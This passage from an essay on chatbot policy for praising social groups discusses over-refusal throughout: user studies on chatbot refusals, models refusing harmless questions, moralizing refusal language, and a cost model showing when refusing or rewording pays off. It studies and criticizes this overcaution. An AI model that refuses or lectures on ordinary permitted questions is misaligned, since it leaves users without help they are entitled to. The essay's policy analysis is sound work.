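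Simpler filters have had a similar effect. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a large collection of web pages that companies use to train language models. They found that its creators, by removing every page containing a word from a blocklist, had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

A filter for complimentary generalizations would probably be even less reliable than one for insults. It would have to look for the name of a group together with a good quality, and that combination also appears in "I'm proud to be Nigerian, and we're known for our music," in a historian's account of the model minority myth, and in a complaint from an Asian student whose teachers expect too much.

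Even a fairly accurate filter could flag more harmless messages than prohibited ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 messages mention a social group and 200 of them contain a compliment that the policy prohibits. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 180 prohibited messages and 490 harmless ones. The same problem arises whenever prohibited messages are rare. The mistakes would disproportionately affect people who write about their own group, because they mention it most.

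A developer could train the model to make these judgements itself, since it can take the whole conversation into account. That would help with the Nigerian user, but the model could still misjudge some requests. The refusals Leidinger and Rogers counted came from the models, not from a separate filter.

### What users think of refusals

Several experiments have asked people how they feel when a chatbot refuses a request. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared different styles of denial. According to the summary in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than those that gave information or pointed to something else.

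Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested partial answers as well. They recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight responses from a chatbot. The requests involved offensive language, dangerous topics, false information or privacy. Participants received a motive to imagine, so someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The chatbot then responded in one of five ways:

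- It refused in a few words, such as "I can't answer that."
- It refused and explained why.
- It declined but offered related information.
- It gave a vague or general answer without saying that it was holding anything back.
- It answered in full.

Participants liked full answers best and short refusals least. Vague answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as short refusals did. Refusals with explanations and offers of related information fell in between. The motive participants imagined made almost no difference overall.

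This result is less encouraging for a rule on compliments than it looks. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", which describes the reply that every group has many talents. OpenAI would treat that reply as evasion. Participants may have preferred such answers partly because they didn't notice that anything was missing, and a company shouldn't take advantage of that.

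Giving test results instead of "Asians are good at maths" is a different kind of response, because it is specific and the model can say openly why it won't generalize. The closest response in the experiment is probably an offer of related information, which people liked less than a vague answer but more than a short refusal. The comparison is loose, because the experiment didn't cover compliments and someone who asks what Asians are good at might consider test results a full answer.

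Zheng and colleagues also found that the nine language models they studied used partial answers less often than other forms of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal. Training may therefore steer models away from the refusals that people mind least.

However, user satisfaction is a poor guide to what a model should say. Participants preferred full answers even when they imagined a harmful motive, which is to be expected, since people who want to offend someone would want help doing it. Their ratings also don't include the views of anyone the joke might target.

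Another reason for caution comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 people saw correct answers, false answers and refusals over 18 interactions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers but preferred false ones to refusals, although they rated the false ones less accurate than the correct ones. A confident claim that "Asians are good at maths" might likewise please more users than a careful answer, whatever the claim's merits.

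In Nahar and colleagues' study, explaining a chatbot's refusals made participants more satisfied only when refusals were infrequent. Occasional refusals also didn't lead participants to consider the chatbot's other answers more accurate. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not ethics, but earlier research that the study summarizes found that people also rate ethical refusals substantially lower. A developer who wants to refuse questions about groups should therefore not expect explanations to make users more satisfied if refusals are frequent.

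### Whether restriction is patronizing

Some people object to restriction, even if it works, because it limits users' autonomy. An adult who asks what Asians are good at can weigh the answer, disbelieve it or look for a better source. If the model refuses, its developer has decided that this adult is not fit to hear a common opinion. Philosophers use the word "paternalism" for interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for that adult's own good.

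The way chatbots refuse can make this worse. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that the language of refusals regulates users' moral values. Refusals open with an apology but then tend to make the matter seem more serious. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) similarly describes refusals as embedding moral and ethical judgements. A user who wanted a fun fact for a quiz could reasonably resent an answer that treats the question as a moral lapse.

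Defenders of restriction can reply that the user isn't the only person affected. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a post from the American AI research institute Ai2, warns that a direct answer to "What's the best country?" risks perpetuating biases. A rule meant to protect Asians from a stereotype isn't for the user's own good, so Mill's principle doesn't exclude it.

This reply is strongest when someone else clearly stands to lose. An employer who asks which nationality to hire for a coding team may turn away a better applicant because of the answer, and the employer's autonomy doesn't include a right to a model's help with that. The reply is much weaker for "What are Asians good at?", because Asian people may never hear the answer and the evidence that it would make the user more prejudiced is weak.

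The reply is also based on the assumption that some users will believe too much or treat people unfairly. That isn't strictly paternalism, but users may find it just as insulting. The developer could answer that the assumption is true of some people, and that a rule for millions of users has to allow for them. This is a fair point, but the same reasoning would justify withholding SAT averages, which careless readers can also misuse.

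Mill's argument is harder to apply to AI developers because he was writing about coercion, and a developer isn't a government. A friend who won't repeat a stereotype hasn't restricted anybody's freedom, and a user who gets no answer from one chatbot can try another or search the web. But going elsewhere helps less if all the leading companies adopt the same restriction, and users can resent condescension even when they are free to leave.

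A restriction is more patronizing when the developer's reason for it is that the user might become prejudiced. If a model declines to say that Asians are naturally good at maths for that reason, the developer is judging the user's character with no evidence except the question. Declining because the evidence doesn't support the claim treats the user as someone who wants the truth.

The objection is strongest when the user belongs to the group. If a proud Nigerian asks what Nigerians are known for and the model withholds praise to protect Nigerians, it overrides the wishes of the Nigerian who asked. A company doesn't have good grounds to do that just because other Nigerians might prefer the restriction.

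Restricting only what a model volunteers largely avoids the objection that restrictions patronize users. A manager who asks for a reference letter for a nurse named Maria has not asked the model to praise her warmth, so the developer does not override the manager's choice if the model leaves out praise that it would not have given a man with the same record.

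## Four possible rules applied to the same requests

A developer could write a rule on group praise in at least four ways, from a ban on every generalization to a limit on what the model adds unprompted. All four would let a model give average SAT scores by ethnic group. They differ on "What are Asians good at?", and two would let a model help an employer choose a nationality to hire.

### The rules and the guidance closest to them

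Each rule concerns protected groups, here including nationalities.

- Rule A, the blanket ban: the model declines to state or repeat any generalization about a protected group, whether it is flattering or not. Sourced averages don't count as generalizations.
- Rule B, the insult rule: the model must not demean a protected group, though it may report an insulting belief without endorsing it. Compliments are allowed, even if nobody asked for them.
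- Rule C, the evidence rule: the model answers, but it doesn't claim that a group has a trait. It gives sourced statistics, history or particular achievements, or it attributes the belief to the people who hold it.
- Rule D, the context rule: the model may give a compliment that the user requests. It must not volunteer one, or use a group trait to judge or describe an individual.

Nobody appears to have published guidance for data labellers on how to handle a question like "What are Asians good at?", but several documents resemble one of these rules.

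The blanket ban is closest to a rule that DeepMind wrote for Sparrow, a research chatbot. One of Sparrow's 23 rules, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), told it not to use stereotypes or make "any other harmful generalising statements about groups of people". The word "other" implies that every stereotype is harmful, including "Asians are good at maths". But a compliment too little known to be a stereotype, such as "Bolivians are good at chess", would break the rule only if it were harmful, and the rule doesn't define harm. Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule did not always agree on whether it had.

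Google researchers wrote more detailed instructions for recognizing generalizations. For *GeniL* (Davani, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), annotators used them to label more than 50,000 sentences in nine languages. Under these instructions, a generalization can be positive, negative or neutral, so "Travelers will find Turks to be exceptionally gracious hosts" counts as one. Annotators then decide whether the sentence promotes the generalization or only mentions it, by asking whether the author seems to believe it. For example, a report that a politician called Turks the most diligent ethnic community in New York only mentions one. The instructions don't cover what a model may write, but a developer could use the same test to apply the evidence rule, which lets a model report a compliment without endorsing it.

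The insult rule resembles guidance from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train chatbots. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge's 83-page document says a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people all pushing a "gay agenda". The chatbot may answer "what's a good joke about gay people?" if the joke isn't insulting and doesn't put gay people at risk. The document also warns workers who mark harmless answers as unsafe that they may be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and only for internal research, so it may not have influenced any commercial chatbot.

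OpenAI's early guidelines for ChatGPT, dated July 2022, are closer to the evidence rule. Kopytoff reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023) that, when asked about a subject like racism, the model was supposed to offer other people's viewpoints rather than "judge one group as good or bad". The nearest equivalent to the context rule is OpenAI's later examples on accents, such as the one about sherpas.

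### The seven requests

The table shows what a model would do if it followed one rule perfectly and had no other rules.

| Request | A: blanket ban | B: insult rule | C: evidence rule | D: context rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are Asians good at? | Declines | May say "Asians are good at maths" | Gives results and achievements | May say "Asians are good at maths" |
| Why are Kenyan runners so successful? | Explains the runners' success without generalizing about Kenyans | May say Kenyans are born athletes | Gives causes that have evidence behind them | Explains the runners' success without adding praise of Kenyans in general |
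| Average SAT maths scores by ethnic group? | Gives the figures | Gives the figures | Gives the figures | Gives the figures |
| List stereotypes about Germans, good and bad | Declines | Lists both kinds | Lists both kinds as beliefs | Lists both kinds |
| I'm proud to be Nigerian. What are we known for? | Shares the user's pride but doesn't answer | May call Nigerians creative | Names people and works | May call Nigerians creative |
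| Write a reference letter for a nurse named Maria | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction | Writes what it would write for a man with the same record |
| Which nationality should I hire for a coding team? | Declines to choose | May name one | May give statistics by country | Declines to choose and suggests a coding test |

The blanket ban is the strictest rule in most rows, but it has no effect on Maria's letter, because calling her warm and devoted is not a generalization about women. Only the context rule covers the letter, since it takes into account why the model chose those words for her.

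Sparrow's results give some evidence that a rule about statements can miss assumptions about individuals. Glaese and colleagues tested it on questions whose text didn't contain the answer, so the right response was "I don't know". After training, accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65%, and the mistakes tended to reinforce stereotypes. The researchers had trained Sparrow both to follow its rules and to give answers people preferred, so the rule on stereotypes probably didn't cause the decline, though it evidently didn't prevent it.

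Both the insult rule and the evidence rule would allow discriminatory answers to the hiring question. The insult rule allows "Hire Indians, they're excellent programmers" because it is a compliment. The evidence rule would let the model rank countries by their results in programming contests. A developer who chose either rule would also need a rule against discrimination, like OpenAI's.

Of the four rules, only the blanket ban would refuse the request for a list of German stereotypes. Someone writing a comedy or preparing a lesson on prejudice needs the list, but doesn't need the model to present the stereotypes as true. Davani and colleagues suggest that a filter on a model's output can arguably allow such mentions.

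The evidence rule is stricter than the context rule on the direct question about Asians, but the context rule is stricter for Maria and the coding team. A developer could combine them, since the evidence rule governs how a model answers a question about a group and the context rule governs how it treats individuals.

### Two questions answered well and badly

A bad answer to "What are Asians good at?" might be:

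> It's important to avoid generalizations, because Asians are a diverse group with many talents and even positive stereotypes can be harmful.

Each of the first two sentences is defensible, but the user has learned nothing and may feel accused of something. The opposite mistake would be to answer that Asians are naturally gifted at maths. A good answer under the evidence rule might be:

> It depends on who you mean, since Asia has more than half the world's people. In the United States, Asian students in the class of 2024 averaged 629 in SAT maths and 599 in reading and writing, compared with 532 and 551 for white students. One likely reason is that many Asian immigrants arrived with degrees. In sport, South Korea's women won every Olympic team archery title from 1988 to 2024. Do you have a particular country or subject in mind?

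This answer doesn't announce that it is avoiding a stereotype, and it covers more than maths.

For the user who is proud to be Nigerian, a bad answer might be:

> It's wonderful that you're proud of your heritage! But Nigeria has more than 250 ethnic groups, so it's hard to say what Nigerians as a whole are known for.

The user almost certainly knows that Nigeria has many ethnic groups. A better answer would be:

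> There's plenty! Chinua Achebe wrote *Things Fall Apart*, and Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1986. Fela Kuti pioneered Afrobeat, and Burna Boy and Tems have won Grammys. Nollywood is one of the world's busiest film industries. Nigerians and Ghanaians have also long argued over who makes the best jollof rice.

This answer also follows the evidence rule, but it is more cheerful because the user is celebrating. It doesn't attribute any trait to Nigerians, and few readers would notice the omission.

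### Objections to each rule

Besides blocking harmless requests, the blanket ban would be hard to enforce. Davani and colleagues searched for sentences that mentioned both a group and an attribute people might associate with it. On average, only 5.9% of them generalized about the group. If a filter blocked every such sentence, about 94% of the sentences it blocked would not be generalizations.

Trained classifiers did better, but not well enough to rely on. The best ones scored about 58 out of 100, where random guessing would score about 6. In Bengali, the best score was 17.8. People also found the task harder in some languages. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), annotators scored 0.87 in English and 0.44 in Arabic. The classifiers also judged one sentence at a time, so they would miss "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!" Newer models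 are probably better at this, but a company would have to check each language separately.

The insult rule is hard to apply because people disagree about what is demeaning. Devinney argues that annotators make value judgements when they decide what counts as a stereotype, and that annotators from outside a group may miss stereotypes about it. An annotator who doesn't know the history of antisemitism might see "Jews are good with money" as a compliment and allow it. A developer could list the exceptions, but the list would differ by country and would never be complete.

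The evidence rule can turn a light question into a lecture. Someone at a pub quiz who asks what Italians are good at probably doesn't want export figures and a paragraph on migration. A model that has learned to replace compliments may also explain why it is replacing them. OpenAI marks a similar habit as a violation in an example where a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company and the model begins with ethical questions. A short answer without the explanation would avoid the problem, but a model may not always give one. Statistics also may not prevent essentialism, as Kay and colleagues' experiments suggest.

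The context rule requires the model to judge why someone is asking, and it may judge wrongly. OpenAI gives this as one reason for writing explicit rules, since a model "rarely knows the user's full situation" or what the user will do with the answer. "Which country has the best programmers?" could come from a curious teenager or from a recruiter who knows not to mention hiring. The model can't easily find out by asking. In its section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells the model never to ask about a user's intent just to decide whether to refuse, and the user could lie anyway.

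A model might also fail to recognize which traits matter. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models rated associations involving income, education and religion as less harmful than people did. The context rule also lets even a model with good judgement assert a false compliment because the user asked for one. Adding the evidence rule would fix this.

### Changing the group

A developer can check any of these rules with a swap test, which means changing the group in a request and seeing whether the model gives the same kind of answer. OpenAI similarly tells its model to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". If "What are Asians good at?" gets statistics and examples, "What are white people good at?" should get them too, though the content can differ. A model that answers only one of the two questions fails the test, whichever one it refuses.

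The swap test is useful partly because annotators may look for only one kind of failure. According to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, xAI told the people who train its chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology". One of its sample prompts was "Is it possible to be racist against white people?" Annotators with these instructions could overlook unfairness towards other groups, and opposite instructions could cause the reverse problem, but the test can detect both kinds of unfairness.

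The two groups being compared should be of the same type. A proud Norwegian should hear about Henrik Ibsen and Edvard Grieg, just as a proud Nigerian hears about Achebe and Fela Kuti. "I'm proud to be white" is a poor comparison, because white is a race that includes people from dozens of countries. The model might reasonably ask where the user's family comes from, as long as it would ask the same of someone who is proud to be Asian.

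Identical treatment is right when the group has no bearing on the task. If the manager changes "Maria" to "Mark" without changing the record, the letter should be just as likely to mention clinical judgement. If the employer asks whether to hire Poles or Indians, the model should suggest a coding test whichever group is named first.

If the rule is to check a question's premise, the model can be justified in answering similar questions about two groups differently when the facts differ. "Why are Kenyan runners so successful?" has a true premise, at least over long distances, so the model should explain their success. If a user asks the same about Swiss runners, the model should say that Switzerland has had much less success.

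History can justify a difference too. "Norwegians are good with money" is a bland compliment, while the same sentence about Jews repeats an old accusation. A word's meaning can also change with the group. Devinney notes that people typically stereotype white and East Asian women as soft, and Black women as strong or angry. Calling a Black woman strong may therefore repeat a stereotype, while calling a white woman strong may contradict one. When a model fails a swap test, the developer should be able to name the fact that explains the difference, and if nobody can, the model is probably biased.

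### When a restriction is worth its cost

Suppose an unrestricted answer does harm with probability *p*, the harm has size *h*, and a needless restriction costs *c*. Restricting the answer prevents an expected harm of *ph*. It also has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because the restriction is needless whenever the answer would have been harmless. Restriction is therefore worthwhile when

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*).

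Suppose a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1 unit and a harmful answer as a loss of 20 (both numbers are invented). Refusing is then better if answering would do harm more than 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%, of the time.

The user loses much less from a reworded answer than from a refusal, but rewording may prevent only part of the harm. If it prevents a share *r*, the threshold becomes *c* ÷ (*c* + *rh*). The table assumes that the user loses 0.1 units and that rewording prevents half the harm. These numbers are invented too.

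| Size of the harm | Refuse if the chance of harm is above | Reword if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units, such as brief annoyance | 33% | 9% |
| 20 units, such as a lasting prejudice | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 200 units, such as a lost job | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Rewording is worthwhile at a much lower risk than refusal is, even though it prevents only half as much harm. If users like the reworded answer just as well, *c* is zero and any reduction in harm is a gain. This is roughly the argument for writing "girls and boys do equally well at maths" instead of "girls do as well as boys".

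The result for "What are Asians good at?" depends on how often the compliment changes a reader's mind. If it gives one reader in 10,000 a lasting false belief, refusal is worthwhile only if that belief is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. Under the table's assumptions, rewording is worthwhile only if the belief is at least about 2,000 times as bad. A developer could reasonably doubt that either condition holds and still choose the reworded answer because it is more accurate.

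The hiring question is at the other extreme. The possible harm is a lost job, which is fairly likely because the employer has said they plan to choose by nationality. Suggesting a coding test would be little burden on the employer. For the proud Nigerian, *c* is unusually large, because a refusal can insult the user as well as leave the question unanswered.

The calculation treats harm as an effect on people. Under Corvi and colleagues' definition, a model does harm whenever it reproduces a stereotype, so *p* would be 1 for every stereotype. Refusal would then always be worthwhile, however small the harm and however annoyed the user. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to prefer a definition based on effects.
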